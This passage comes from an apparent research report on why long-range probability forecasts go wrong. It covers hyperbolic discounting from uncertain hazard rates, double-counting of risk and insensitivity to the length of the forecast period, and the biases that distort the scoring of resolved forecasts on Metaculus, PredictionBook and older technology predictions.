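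There is even less evidence at the horizons that matter for technology. In the studies of time that Soderberg and colleagues collected, the near and distant dates were usually no more than a year apart, and only a handful of gaps approached ten years. Among the shorter gaps, the effect grew by about 0.001 standard deviations for each extra day. At that rate, a gap of 34 years would produce an effect of about 12 standard deviations, which is absurd. If the effect is real, it must level off somewhere, but these data do not show where.

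The participants also differ from the people who make long-range forecasts. In the 78-laboratory project, their average age was under 22. Lermer and colleagues studied professionals, but these were risk managers in a concrete frame of mind rather than engineers estimating a date for fusion power, and the study did not vary the date.

Even the direction of any bias is unclear. If distance makes all events seem less likely, the forecaster will underestimate the technology's 40 percent chance of arriving by 2060. If distance makes unlikely events seem more likely and likely ones less likely, the result depends on how she thinks about the question. Forty percent is a middling probability, but with a constant hazard rate it comes from a chance of only 1.5 percent in each year. If she works year by year, she is judging a series of unlikely events, and distance should make the later ones seem more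 likely than they are.

Asking about a deadline also limits the error, because "by 2060" includes the near future. If the forecaster judges the first ten years correctly but sets the hazard rate a tenth too low in every later year, her answer will be 37.8 percent instead of 40. If she sets it a tenth too high, her answer will be 42.1 percent. The incentive to report early dates could move her answer much further, to 54.7 percent in the earlier example.

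The two versions of the theory make opposite predictions about how people will judge a distant disaster with a 1 percent chance. One implies that people will neglect it because it feels unreal, and the other that they will exaggerate it because unlikely events seem to belong in the distant future. Wakslak suggests, for example, that managers may give more weight to a freak accident or a severe market crash when they plan for the long term. Because the theory can accommodate both results, it is not much use for correcting a forecast.

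The amount of detail in a question could also matter. Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler showed in 1994 that people's probability judgements depend on whether a description spells out the ways an event could happen. A forecaster may think of several routes to a technology that is nearly ready, but only of "a breakthrough" for one that is decades away. Listing the routes to each might then raise her forecast more for the distant technology, because she had not already thought of them. But if she thinks about distant events only in outline, she might pay less attention to the list.

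A cleaner test would use events whose true probability does not depend on the date. Researchers could ask some forecasters for the chance of a very large volcanic eruption during 2030, and others for the chance during 2060. The long-run rate of such eruptions is nearly constant over 30 years, so a consistent difference between the answers would have to come from how people think about the two years. Most technologies do not allow this comparison, because their hazard rate may really change.

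### Delay as a sign of risk

People may also discount a delayed reward because they think delay makes it less likely to arrive. Wakslak and colleagues describe two rival accounts of how delay and risk are connected. The first, which they attribute to Ernst Fehr, is that people discount the future because they associate it with uncertainty. The second, from Howard Rachlin and colleagues, is that people treat an unlikely prize as a delayed one, because they would have to play many times on average before winning it. Other researchers have criticised both accounts.

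Peter Sozou gave the first idea a precise form in 1998, in *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates*. Suppose that someone is perfectly patient but thinks a promised reward could fall through at any time. If she knows the hazard rate λ, the chance that the reward is still available after t years is e^(−λt), and she will discount it exponentially. But if she is unsure of the hazard rate, she has to average over the possible values. When her uncertainty follows an exponential distribution with mean k, the average is

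∫ from 0 to ∞ of (1/k)e^(−λ/k) · e^(−λt) dλ = 1/(1 + kt)

This is the hyperbolic formula from the start of the report, with k in place of α. If k is 0.1, a reward due in 34 years has a 22.7 percent chance of arriving, so she values it exactly as a hyperbolic discounter would, although she is not impatient. If she knew the hazard rate was 10 percent, the chance would be only 3.3 percent. The chance is higher when she is unsure of the rate because a promise that has lasted ten years was probably a safe one, and by then her expected hazard rate has halved to 5 percent.

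However, risk cannot easily explain the steepest discounting. Thaler's respondents wanted $20 in a month in place of $15 now. If they did not mind waiting and cared only about the expected payment, they must have thought there was a 25 percent chance that the money would not arrive, which seems high for a hypothetical payment.

James Andreoni and Charles Sprenger tested whether people treat risk and delay alike in *Risk Preferences Are Not Time Preferences* (2012). They had participants divide money between a sooner payment, c₁, and a later one, c₂. If the payments arrive with probabilities p₁ and p₂, the standard theory assumes that people maximise

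p₁u(c₁) + p₂D·u(c₂)

where u is the value of a payment and D is the discount for the delay. Cutting both probabilities from 100 to 50 percent halves the whole expression, so the best division of the money stays the same. In the experiment, people divided the money quite differently when the payments were certain. The standard theory worked well as long as every payment was risky and broke down when certain payments were available.

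Andreoni and Sprenger concluded that people value certainty for its own sake, which fits Keren and Roelofsma's experiment with florins. Bin Miao and Songfa Zhong agreed in 2015 that attitudes to risk and to the timing of payments are separate, but argued that a preference for certainty is not the reason. On either view, a person's caution about gambles is a poor predictor of how steeply she discounts the future.

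The habit of treating later promises as riskier could mislead a forecaster who applies it to technologies. Each extra year is another chance for something to go wrong with a promise, but a later deadline gives a technology more time to succeed. Few people would make this mistake when comparing "by 2040" with "by 2060", but someone who sees only one of the dates might.

### Counting the same risk twice

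If a discount rate already includes some doubt about whether a reward will arrive, anyone who adjusts for that doubt separately will count it twice.

Suppose a ticket pays $100 in ten years if a technology exists by then, and a trader believes the chance is 40 percent. She discounts at 3 percent a year for the wait, and also thinks there is a 5 percent chance each year that the exchange will collapse and never pay. An analyst who wants to recover her belief from the price she will pay should correct once for the wait and once for the risk of collapse, which gives 40 percent. But if he estimates her discount rate from other long-dated tickets on the same exchange, that rate will already include the risk of collapse, and correcting for the risk again gives 67 percent. This error is easy to miss because 67 percent is a plausible probability, though over 34 years the same mistake would give an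 impossible 229 percent.

Doubt can also be counted twice when estimating the incentive to report early dates. The average discount rate in the meta-analysis of experiments, 33 percent, may already reflect participants' doubts about being paid. Anyone who adds 5 percent for the chance that a forecasting site will close may be counting some of that doubt again, and would then overestimate how far the forecaster should shift her report.

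A forecast can also account for the risk that something will stop the technology from being developed. Suppose a 40 percent chance of a technology by 2060 already allows for a 10 percent chance that a major war will end the research. A government deciding how much to spend now on preparing for the technology would count the war twice if it reduced the expected benefits by another 10 percent because of that risk. It would be acting as though the chance of the technology were 36 percent. It should reduce the benefits further only for events that would destroy them even if the technology arrived.

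## Failing to adjust a probability to the length of the period

A forecaster can also go wrong by paying too little attention to the length of the period. Suppose she gives the technology a 40 percent chance of arriving by the end of 2060, but would have said 38 percent if asked about 2040. With a constant hazard rate, a 40 percent chance by 2060 would imply a 19 percent chance by 2040.

Forecasters who fail to adjust a probability to the length of the period show time-window insensitivity. A forecaster can make this error without being impatient. She may have no score to wait for, and 2060 may feel as real to her as 2040. She judges how strong the causes for and against the event are, then turns that judgement into a probability without considering how long the causes have to act. The error affects only unscheduled events, not those with a set date, such as elections.

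### Three months or six

Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner describe the best-known example in their book *Superforecasting* (2015). In early 2012 the Syrian army was suffering mass defections and fighting had reached the capital, but President Bashar al-Assad still had well-armed supporters and powerful allies in the region. Someone who found the arguments on each side equally strong might have put the chance of his regime falling at 50 percent, whatever the deadline.

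The psychologist Barbara Mellers asked one randomly chosen group for the chance that the regime would fall within three months, and another for the chance that it would fall within six. She tested both ordinary participants in a forecasting tournament and "superforecasters", the small group with the best records. Each person saw only one version, so no one could answer the six-month question by raising their three-month estimate.

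| | Within three months | Within six months | Six-month chance if the hazard rate is constant | Implied chance of falling in months four to six, if still in power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary forecasters | 40% | 41% | 64% | 1.7% |
| Superforecasters | 15% | 24% | 28% | 10.6% |

The last two columns are calculated from the answers. The ordinary forecasters' answers are consistent with each other only if the danger to Assad almost disappeared after three months, whereas the superforecasters' answers require only a modest decline.

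Tetlock (2015), in *Edge Master Class 2015*, gave the periods as six and twelve months, but the calculation is the same because the longer period is still twice the shorter. He explained the error as attribute substitution, in which people replace a hard question with an easier one. Here they judge which side has the better arguments instead of how likely the regime is to fall by a certain date.

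The Assad question is an extreme case. On the other questions that Mellers and colleagues studied, ordinary forecasters did adjust their probabilities to the length of the period, though by less than they should have.

### From causes to numbers

Tetlock and colleagues suggest that this error arises because people asked for a probability often judge a propensity instead, such as how strongly a country's capabilities and intentions push it towards building a nuclear weapon. A propensity has no upper limit, so people need some way of converting it into a probability between 0 and 1. It also has no period attached to it. Once people think of a regime as aggressive, they continue to think so until they learn something new. They then anchor on the probability they chose for the first period and adjust it too little for longer periods.

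People who try to adjust for the length of the period may take a shortcut and add or average the yearly chances. The size of the error depends on the yearly chance and the number of years.

| Yearly chance | Period | Correct | Adding | Averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5 years | 4.9% | 5% | 1% |
| 1% | 25 years | 22.2% | 25% | 1% |
| 1% | 100 years | 63.4% | 100% | 1% |
| 4% | 5 years | 18.5% | 20% | 4% |
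| 4% | 25 years | 64.0% | 100% | 4% |
| 4% | 100 years | 98.3% | 400% | 4% |

Adding yearly probabilities double-counts cases where the event happens in more than one year. The error is small while the total is small, but over a long enough period the sum exceeds 100 percent. Averaging the yearly probabilities is wrong from the second year onwards. For a 1 percent yearly risk over 25 years, the correct answer is about 22 percent, but adding gives 25 percent and averaging gives 1 percent.

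### When people know the yearly risk

In several experiments, researchers told people the risk for one year and asked them to estimate it for longer periods. *Understanding cumulative risk* (McCloy, Byrne and Johnson-Laird, 2009) reviews the main ones. In 1997 James Doyle asked people to imagine a house with a 0.5 percent chance of damage from a natural hazard each year, and to estimate the chance that it would be damaged at least once over periods from a month to 50 years. He also used other yearly risks and asked similar questions about contraceptives failing.

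For natural hazards, 16 percent of participants did not realise that the chance must keep rising with time, and for contraceptives 28 percent did not. Most participants had some method of calculation, but nobody used the correct one. The most common method was to multiply the yearly chance by the number of years. For the house, this gives 25 percent over 50 years, close to the correct 22 percent. At higher yearly risks, some participants arrived at probabilities above 100 percent.

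People did worse when they had to estimate the chance of escaping harm, which falls with time. A quarter of Doyle's participants did not realise this for natural hazards, and half did not for contraceptives. Harriet Shaklee and Baruch Fischhoff had found in 1990 that only half of their participants realised that the chance of avoiding pregnancy falls the longer someone relies on a contraceptive. Those who realised this often underestimated how fast the chance falls.

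In *Cumulative risk judgments and choice*, De La Maza, Azevedo and colleagues asked people in an online survey about the risk of floods over long periods. The answers formed two clusters, one that severely underestimated the risk and one that moderately overestimated it, as one would expect if some people averaged probabilities and others added them.

The average of such answers can look accurate even when every individual answer is wrong. If the yearly chance of a flood is 1 percent, the chance of at least one flood in 30 years is 26 percent. If one person in six says 1 percent and the rest say 30 percent, the average answer is about 25 percent.

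These experiments mostly test arithmetic, because participants start with a yearly figure and only have to convert it. The people who answered the question about Assad had no such figure. Adding may therefore be common in experiments on floods and contraceptives but rare in technology forecasts, where few people start with a yearly chance.

### One trip or a lifetime of driving

The length of the period also affects how people respond to a risk when someone has calculated the probability for them. In the 1970s few American motorists wore seat belts. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein estimated in *Accident Probabilities and Seat Belt Usage* that one car trip in 3.5 million ended in a death and one in 100,000 in a disabling injury. An American made about 800 trips a year, or 40,000 in 50 years of driving. Over those 50 years, the chance of death was about 1 percent and that of at least one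 disabling injury was 33 percent.

Seventy-nine people, mostly students, were randomly divided into two groups. One group saw the chances of harm on a single car trip, and the other saw the chances over 40,000 trips. In the first group, 10 percent thought the information would change their use of seat belts, whereas 39 percent of the second group expected to wear them more. A law requiring seat belts or air bags was supported by 54 percent of the first group and 78 percent of the second.

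Part of this difference probably came from the accompanying text. The first group also read that seat belts were "just not necessary", and the second that wearing them was "quite important". Slovic and colleagues did not check whether anyone's driving habits changed.

*Broad Bracketing for Low Probability Events* (Chaudhry, Hand and Kunreuther, 2020) reports a cleaner test with money at stake. In each of 15 rounds, participants could either give up $0.45 or take a 1 percent chance of losing $45. Half learned that the gamble had a 1 percent chance of a loss in one play, and the other half that it had a 26 percent chance of at least one loss in 30 plays. Both figures describe the same gamble, so anybody who could convert between them should have made the same choice in either group.

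In the first round, about 58 percent of those who saw the one-play figure paid the $0.45, and those who saw the 30-play figure were 12 percentage points more likely to pay. When Chaudhry and colleagues presented the choice as flood insurance, the difference was 15 points. Among people who lived in flood-prone areas, it was 6 points, perhaps because 72 percent of those who saw only the yearly figure bought the insurance. The effect did not fade over the 15 rounds, even though participants learned after each round whether a loss had occurred.

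People do seem to notice the length of the period, even if they cannot convert a probability from one period to another. In a further experiment that varied the probability and the period separately, larger probabilities made people more cautious, but less so when the period was longer. If people ignored the period completely, a 26 percent chance over 200 years would worry them as much as a 26 percent chance over 30 years, although the yearly risk is nearly seven times smaller.

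### Forecasts over decades

Forecasters who think about a subject professionally adjust for time, though often by too little. Tetlock and colleagues analysed forecasts made by 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997, some of them specialists. The forecasts were about whether particular countries would openly acquire nuclear weapons and, in 1997, whether borders would change. Each person gave probabilities for 5, 10 and 25 years at the same time, after reading that the probability could never fall as the period grew.

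On average, forecasts rose by 4 percentage points between 5 and 10 years and by another 8 between 10 and 25. Tetlock and colleagues then used compounding and adding to calculate what each person's longer-range forecasts should have been, given the five-year forecast. The compounded figures differed from the forecasts people actually gave by 8 points on average, and the added figures differed by 10. When the five-year forecast was 10 percent or more, the later forecasts were usually lower than the compounded figures.

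These comparisons are imprecise because the scale allowed only multiples of 10 percent. A five-year answer of 10 percent could stand for anything from 5 to 15 percent, which compounds to between 23 and 56 percent over 25 years. About 65 percent of all answers were zero. Many of these presumably stood for a few percent, but compounding leaves them at zero over any period.

The 1997 group also estimated the chance that somebody would use a nuclear weapon in combat within 10, 25, 50 and 100 years. The table compares their average answers with the probabilities that the 10-year average would imply if the hazard rate were constant.

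| Horizon | Other forecasters | Implied by their 10-year average | Proliferation specialists | Implied by their 10-year average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 13% | 13% | 5% | 5% |
| 25 years | 18% | 29% | 11% | 12% |
| 50 years | 30% | 50% | 29% | 23% |
| 100 years | 42% | 75% | 40% | 40% |

The specialists seem to have compounded almost perfectly, while the non-specialists fell far short at 100 years. The table is weak evidence that any individual was insensitive to the length of the period, however, because a group's average can rise too slowly even when each member compounds correctly. Suppose half of the non-specialists said zero for the first ten years, 30 percent said 10 percent, and 20 percent said 50 percent. Their average would be 13 percent, with roughly the spread that Tetlock and colleagues report. If each of them then compounded correctly, the averages for the longer periods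 would be 23, 32 and 40 percent, which are close to the actual answers. Those who already expected war within a decade or two could not go much higher, and those who said zero would stay there.

### The anchor decides the direction

A forecaster who adjusts too little for the length of the period can understate or overstate a probability, depending on which period she starts from. If she starts from a 1 percent chance of a disaster each year and raises it only to 5 percent for the century, she greatly understates the long-term risk. A forecaster who starts from a 40 percent chance of the technology by 2060 and lowers it only to 30 percent for the next five years greatly overstates the short-term chance, which would be 7 percent at a constant hazard rate.

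The Assad answers alone cannot show which of the two happened. Assuming a constant hazard rate, if 40 percent was right for three months, the six-month answer was 23 points too low. If 41 percent was right for six months, the three-month answer should have been 23 percent, so it was 17 points too high.

An error in the first estimate can also cancel an error in adjusting it for a longer period. Tetlock and colleagues point out that a forecaster who starts much too high, at 50 percent for five years, may be more accurate at 25 years if she raises her estimate only to 60 percent.

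Time-window insensitivity can cancel time preference in the same way. Suppose the correct chance for 2060 is 40 percent, and a forecaster correctly puts the chance for the first ten years at 14 percent. She then raises her estimate only half as much as she should for the longer period, so she believes the chance for 2060 is 27 percent. If she also discounts her score at 3 percent a year and fully exploits the incentive described earlier, she will report about 40 percent, which is correct even though both her belief and her motive were faulty.

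Insensitivity to the length of the period may also explain part of the overestimation that Hoga and Lehmann found on Metaculus, where most forecasts covered only months. Forecasters who judge how plausible a war or a breakthrough is, and barely lower their probability for such a short period, will overestimate unscheduled events but not scheduled ones.

Sorting the Metaculus forecasts by horizon would help distinguish this explanation from discounting. If people anchor on a general sense of plausibility, the overestimate should shrink as the period gets longer, whereas discounting should make the overestimate grow over the first few decades.

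### When nearly flat answers are reasonable

Similar probabilities for different periods can be reasonable when nearly all the chance of the event comes early. Suppose a company has enough money for one test of a fusion device next year, and no other company is trying the same design. A forecaster would have good reason to give the design a 30 percent chance of working within two years and a 31 percent chance within ten.

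Doubt about whether an event is possible at all can have a similar effect. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 60 percent chance that a technology cannot work. If it can, she expects it to have a 10 percent chance of arriving each year. Her probability that it arrives within T years is

P = 0.4 × (1 − 0.9^T)

| Horizon | Her probability | Constant hazard rate with the same five-year figure |
|---|---|---|
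| 5 years | 16% | 16% |
| 10 years | 26% | 30% |
| 25 years | 37% | 59% |
| 50 years | 39.8% | 83% |
| 100 years | 40.0% | 97% |

The forecaster has taken full account of the length of the period, though her answers for 50 and 100 years might suggest otherwise if seen alone. Those answers are close together because her probability can never exceed the 40 percent chance that the technology is possible.

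The same reasoning shows what the forecasters in the Assad study would have had to believe. Let p be the chance that the regime was vulnerable, and q the chance that a vulnerable regime falls in any three months. The three-month answer is pq and the six-month answer is pq(2 − q). The superforecasters' answers fit a p of 37.5 percent and a q of 40 percent, which is a reasonable view of a civil war. The ordinary forecasters' answers fit only a p of 41 percent and a q of 97.5 percent, which would mean that Assad was either completely safe or almost certain to fall within three months. Probably few of them believed this.

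Assad's regime lasted until December 2024. If it had faced a constant 15 percent chance of falling every three months, its chance of surviving that long would have been less than one in a thousand. This is only one outcome, but it illustrates that a constant hazard rate can be a poor standard for judging other people's forecasts.

Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that their forecasters may have expected risks to change over time, which would make compounding a constant rate the wrong test, but they reject this explanation for 1997 to 2022. Even if the risks were constant, forecasters who were unsure of the size of the risks should have given probabilities that rose less steeply with the length of the period than the formula implies. The whole dataset contains only three changes of nuclear status, too few to show how much doubt was reasonable.

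A second forecast some years later can help to show whether a forecaster gives similar answers for periods of different lengths because she doubts that the technology is possible or because she is insensitive to the length of the period. The forecaster in the last table gives the technology a 26 percent chance of arriving within ten years. If ten years pass without it, she should lower the chance that it is possible from 40 percent to 19 percent, and her forecast for the following ten years to 12 percent. If she still says 26 percent, and has learned nothing else that makes the technology more likely, her doubt does not justify the similar answers.

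## What resolved forecasts show as the horizon lengthens

Forecasts may become less accurate as the horizon lengthens, because more can happen that nobody foresaw. They may also become biased, so that events happen less often, or more often, than people expected. The distortions described in the earlier sections would produce a bias, whereas ignorance alone would tend to produce errors in both directions. Checking for either problem requires forecasts old enough to score, and long-range forecasts are easy to score wrongly.

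### Early events distort the record

In 2019 a magnitude 7.1 earthquake struck near Ridgecrest, in the part of California where the US Geological Survey had forecast a less than 10 percent chance of a large earthquake by 2038. Lehmann uses this case to illustrate the surprisingly-early bias, in which the record includes events that happen early but leaves out forecasts that are still open. Areas that have had no large earthquake don't yet count as evidence for the Survey's forecasts, because one could still strike before the deadline. The record may therefore make the Survey seem to have underestimated the danger.

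Suppose 1,000 technologies each have a 40 percent chance of arriving by the end of 2060, with a constant hazard rate, and a forecaster correctly says 40 percent for every one. By the end of 2036, about 140 will have arrived and the other 860 questions will still be open. A researcher who downloads the resolved questions will therefore find 140 forecasts of 40 percent, all for technologies that arrived. If the dataset also contains 1,000 correct forecasts of 40 percent for events that could happen by the end of 2036, about 400 of those events will have happened and 600 will not. In total, about 540 of the 1,140 resolved forecasts, or 47 percent, will be for events that happened, so the forecasts will appear seven points too low even though every probability was correct.

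Lehmann simulated 100,000 independent events, each with its own deadline, and a forecaster who knew the true probability of every event. At each of nine dates before the last deadline, the events resolved so far had happened more often than the forecaster said they would. Once every deadline had passed, the frequencies matched the forecasts almost exactly.

A few early events can distort a real dataset. In August 2024, Lehmann collected 435,259 forecasts on 2,018 resolved events from Metaculus. For 35 of the events, or 1.7 percent, the deadline had not yet passed. One question was whether the Taliban would capture the presidential palace in Kabul by September 2026, which they had done in 2021. Including these 35 events raised the frequency of events, for a given forecast, by 1.47 percentage points. For comparison, the difference between scheduled and unscheduled events in the Metaculus test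 described earlier was about 3.5 points for events that happened 30 percent of the time.

The remedy is to drop every forecast whose deadline has not passed, even if the question has already resolved. Metaculus does this in its public track record, but it leaves very few long-range forecasts. Metaculus opened in 2015, so any of its questions that had a deadline more than 12 years away and has already resolved must have resolved early, and has to be dropped when measuring calibration.

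The bias makes forecasts look too low, so a researcher who does not remove the early events could miss a real overestimate, such as one caused by discounting.

### Nuclear weapons and borders over 25 years

Tetlock and colleagues avoided the bias by waiting until 2022, when the last of their forecasts from 1988 and 1997 came due. They asked 21 nuclear questions in both 1988 and 1997, and 40 questions about secession and borders in 1997. A yes on a nuclear question required both a declaration and a test.

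Fifteen of the 47 forecasters counted as nuclear specialists because they had worked or published on the subject. Nine of the 34 who answered the border questions counted as border specialists. The others were well-educated generalists.

Within 25 years, 5 of the 42 nuclear questions and 9 of the 40 border questions had resolved yes. The table gives average Brier scores, where lower is better. The "base rate" columns show what someone would have scored by giving every question the same probability, equal to the share of events that happened in that period. Nobody could have known that share in advance, so the benchmark is demanding.

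| Horizon | Nuclear: specialists | Nuclear: generalists | Nuclear: base rate | Borders: specialists | Borders: generalists | Borders: base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| 10 years | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| 25 years | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

Errors grew with the horizon for both groups and both subjects, about 2.5 times as fast for borders as for nuclear weapons. Part of this growth comes from more events happening over 25 years than over five, rather than from a loss of skill. When almost nothing changes within five years, anyone who gives nearly every event a probability of zero scores well.

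Comparing the forecasters with the base rate allows for this. The nuclear specialists did no better than the base rate at five years, but their scores were about two-thirds better at ten years and about half better at 25. On borders, both groups were about a third better than the base rate at five and ten years but only about a tenth better at 25. These proportions are rough because the published scores have only two decimal places. The five-year nuclear result also depends on a single event, Pakistan's tests in 1998.

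Expertise helped with nuclear forecasts but not with border forecasts. At 25 years, nuclear specialists gave an average probability of 72 percent to the changes that happened and 9 percent to those that didn't, compared with 52 and 13 percent for generalists. Border specialists gave 37 and 14 percent, slightly worse than the generalists' 41 and 14. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that the engineering needed for a bomb follows well-understood principles, while the politics of secession does not. A technology that needs only more engineering may likewise be easier to forecast than one that needs a new idea.

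The forecasts did not err consistently in one direction. On average, nuclear forecasts were 2 percentage points too high at five years, about right at ten and 6 points too high at 25, while border forecasts were 3, 1 and 3 points too low at the same horizons. Discounting or a general habit of expecting too much change would have made both sets too high.

Even the six-point overestimate depends on a few events. Iran was on both lists, so if it had tested a weapon in 2008, two more of the 42 nuclear questions would have resolved yes. The share of events that happened would have risen from 12 to 17 percent, removing most of the overestimate.

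The nuclear specialists overestimated the danger less than the generalists did, although Tetlock and colleagues had expected that specialists might exaggerate a danger they were paid to study. When the specialists gave a country more than a 50 percent chance, they were wrong 23 percent of the time, compared with 45 percent for the generalists.

This is the best evidence on judgement over 25 years, and Tetlock and colleagues are frank about its weaknesses. They chose slow-changing subjects to give the forecasters a chance of doing well, and describe the result as "posing easy questions in a placid period of history". The forecasters had about a minute for each country. The nuclear specialists also assigned nuclear war a lower probability than the generalists did, so one nuclear war before 2007 would have made the specialists the less accurate group on that question.

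The results are also weak evidence about the effect of incentives. The forecasters answered anonymously and had no obvious gain from a question resolving yes early, so the theory of discounted scores predicts no distortion here.

### Why longer waits can go with better scores

Online forecasting sites have far more forecasts, though over shorter periods. PredictionBook, which opened in 2008, lets anyone post a prediction, attach a probability and later judge whether it came true. It has no prizes or rankings. The finding mentioned earlier, that people on PredictionBook and Metaculus overestimate the chance that the answer is yes, comes from 47,548 PredictionBook forecasts and 798 Metaculus questions.

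The next table groups the PredictionBook forecasts by how long they took to resolve. The last two columns come from straight lines fitted to half of the data from people with at least 25 forecasts. The lines fit poorly beyond the first year, so these columns are only a rough guide.

| Time until resolution | Forecasts | Average Brier score | How often events given 50% happened | How often events given 80% happened |
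|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 year | 36,248 | 0.162 | 45% | 74% |
| 1–3 years | 7,081 | 0.162 | 35% | 62% |
| 3–5 years | 2,850 | 0.149 | 36% | 63% |
| Over 5 years | 1,369 | 0.140 | 32% | 58% |

Forecasts that took longer to resolve overestimated probabilities more, yet they had better Brier scores. This is partly because the Brier score also improves when events are easier to predict. Suppose a forecaster gives 20 percent to each of 100 events. If 20 of them happen, she is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.16. If only 10 happen, her forecasts were twice as high as they should have been, but her score improves to 0.10 because fewer of the events she thought unlikely happened.

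The PredictionBook questions that took longer to resolve seem to have been easier. Even if every forecast had been perfectly calibrated, the average score would have improved from 0.138 for questions that took less than a year to 0.118 for those that took more than five. The actual scores improved only slightly more than that. People gave more confident answers to the questions that took longer, mostly low probabilities for events that didn't happen.

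Comparing forecasts on the same question removes differences in difficulty between questions. On PredictionBook, questions that stayed open longer received more accurate forecasts on average, but on questions with at least ten forecasts, later forecasts on the same question tended to be more accurate. Metaculus forecasts also improved as resolution approached, but across questions there was no clear relation between duration and accuracy.

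Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. For example, a forecaster might score 0.20 on an election six months ahead and 0.10 a week ahead. She might also score 0.02 ten years ahead and 0.01 one year ahead on whether a stable monarchy will survive. She improves on both questions as the date approaches, but pooling her four forecasts makes the two made furthest in advance look best.

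The growth in overestimation is also suspect, because the table sorts forecasts by how long they took to resolve, not by their deadlines. If 1,000 unscheduled events each have a 40 percent chance of happening within five years, at a constant hazard rate, about 335 will happen in the first four years and 65 in the fifth. The questions about the other 600 will resolve no at the five-year deadline. Only about 10 percent of the 665 questions that take more than four years to resolve will therefore resolve yes. A correct forecast of 40 percent will look 30 points too high in that group and 60 points too low among the questions that resolve sooner, all of which resolve yes.

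So overestimation could appear to grow with time even if forecasts were equally good at every horizon. This effect cannot explain why forecasts that resolved within a year were also too high, since early yes answers should have made that group look too low. The overestimation is probably real, though it may not grow with the horizon. PredictionBook records both each forecast's deadline and the date it was judged, so a researcher could test for that growth by sorting the forecasts by deadline.

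The Metaculus figures have the same problem. The site's combined forecasts were well calibrated less than a year before resolution and tended to be too high further out. Their scores also got worse, unlike those on PredictionBook, going from 0.151 within a year to about 0.17 at longer horizons.

### Old forecasts of technology

None of these records is mainly about technology. Technology forecasts go back much further, but most are hard to score. In 2019 Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, searched for past long-range forecasts to judge how far to trust its own, and found little it could learn from.

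Many of the old forecasts were too vague to check. A 1964 forecast that "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" would exist by 2000 could be right or wrong depending on what counts as a high IQ. A 1980 forecast that the world would have 6.35 billion people in 2000 is easy to check, but like most of the others it came without a probability, so it can't be used to test calibration. Open Philanthropy also found few cases where anyone had made simple forecasts of the same things for comparison, or had planned to check the answers.

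Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, reviewed the few attempts to score such forecasts and added one of their own. The success rates vary widely.

| Forecasts | Horizon | What counted as a success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dated technology forecasts | Up to 10 years | Event close to the forecast year | 38–39% |
| Dated technology forecasts | 11 years or more | Event close to the forecast year | 14% |
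| Mental health care, made in 1981 | 30 years | Predicted outcome was correct | 72% |
| 100 innovations, made in 1967 | 33 years | A panel judged the forecast good and timely | Under 50% |
| Military technology, made in the 1990s | 20–30 years | Technology available by 2020 | 76% |

The first two rows come from *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* by Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013). They counted a forecast as successful if the event happened within 30 percent of the horizon on either side of the forecast year. A forecast made 20 years ahead could therefore be off by six years and still count as successful, while one made five years ahead could be off by a year and a half.

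This is much harder than predicting that a technology will exist by a certain year. Suppose a technology has a constant hazard rate and a 50 percent chance of arriving within 20 years. If a forecaster names the twentieth year, the chance that the technology will arrive between years 14 and 26 is only 21 percent. The same calculation gives 21 percent for a five-year forecast, because the permitted error shrinks in proportion. The scoring rule may therefore explain why Fye and colleagues found such low success rates, but it does not obviously explain the drop after ten years. They excluded forecasts made more than 20 years ahead as outliers, so the 14 percent figure does not cover 25-year forecasts.

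Fye and colleagues also found that forecasters were as likely to put an event too late as too early, which at face value is evidence against a tendency to predict dates that are too early. But we can't measure how many years off a forecast was until the event happens. If the comparison covers only events that had happened, it leaves out the most over-optimistic forecasts, those of technologies that still have not arrived. The surprisingly-early bias distorts forecasts of dates as well as probabilities.

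The forecasts from 1967 hint more clearly at overestimation. Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations that they called "very likely" before the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, reports that a panel judged fewer than half of the forecasts good and timely. If "very likely" meant at least 80 percent, Kahn and Wiener's forecasts were more than 30 percentage points too high. However, they may have been less confident about some items, and writing a popular book involves different incentives from making a scored forecast.

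The mental health study is too small to show much. Its forecasters expected nine developments to happen and nine not to, and they were right about 13 of the 18. Someone tossing a coin would get at least 13 right about 5 percent of the time.

Kott and Perconti took 81 statements from five sources, including a magazine article, a research report and a novel by an army intelligence officer. Ten senior US Army scientists and engineers judged how far each had come true. A technology counted if anyone in the world had a tested system, was selling it or was using it experimentally. Statements that were partly right received partial credit, and the average score was 0.76.

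The scoring behind that figure was strict in some ways and lenient in others. Kott and Perconti removed the forecasters' caveats, so "possible if research succeeds" became a plain prediction. They also scored the forecasts in 2018, two years before the deadline, so a few technologies could still have arrived in time. But they left out statements too vague to assess, and had no simple benchmark to show how hard the rest were. Their list includes one forecast that laser weapons would not be available on aircraft or ground vehicles and another that a laser on an aircraft would be able to destroy other aircraft. These can't both be true, so a mixed success rate on that subject was guaranteed.

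In *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?*, Kott and Perconti (2025) again put accuracy at "76% or better", depending on the definition. No large new study scoring long-range technology forecasts seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026.

Kott and Perconti acknowledge a further weakness in scoring a list of predictions. It counts predicted technologies that failed to arrive, but not technologies that arrived unpredicted. A cautious forecaster can therefore score well by listing only what is already in development. Scoring a list is also much more likely to show that a forecaster expected too much than too little.

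The kind of technology seems to matter at least as much as the horizon. In Kott and Perconti's study, forecasts about sensing, computing and communication scored 0.87 on average, compared with 0.65 for weapons, vehicles and protection. In Albright's study, about 80 percent of the forecasts about computers and communication were correct, compared with fewer than half in every other field. Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts about computers and robots did better. Albright's explanation is that computing had been getting steadily cheaper and more capable since before 1967, so forecasters could extend a trend. If that is right, there is less reason for confidence in forecasts about a technology that depends on a breakthrough.

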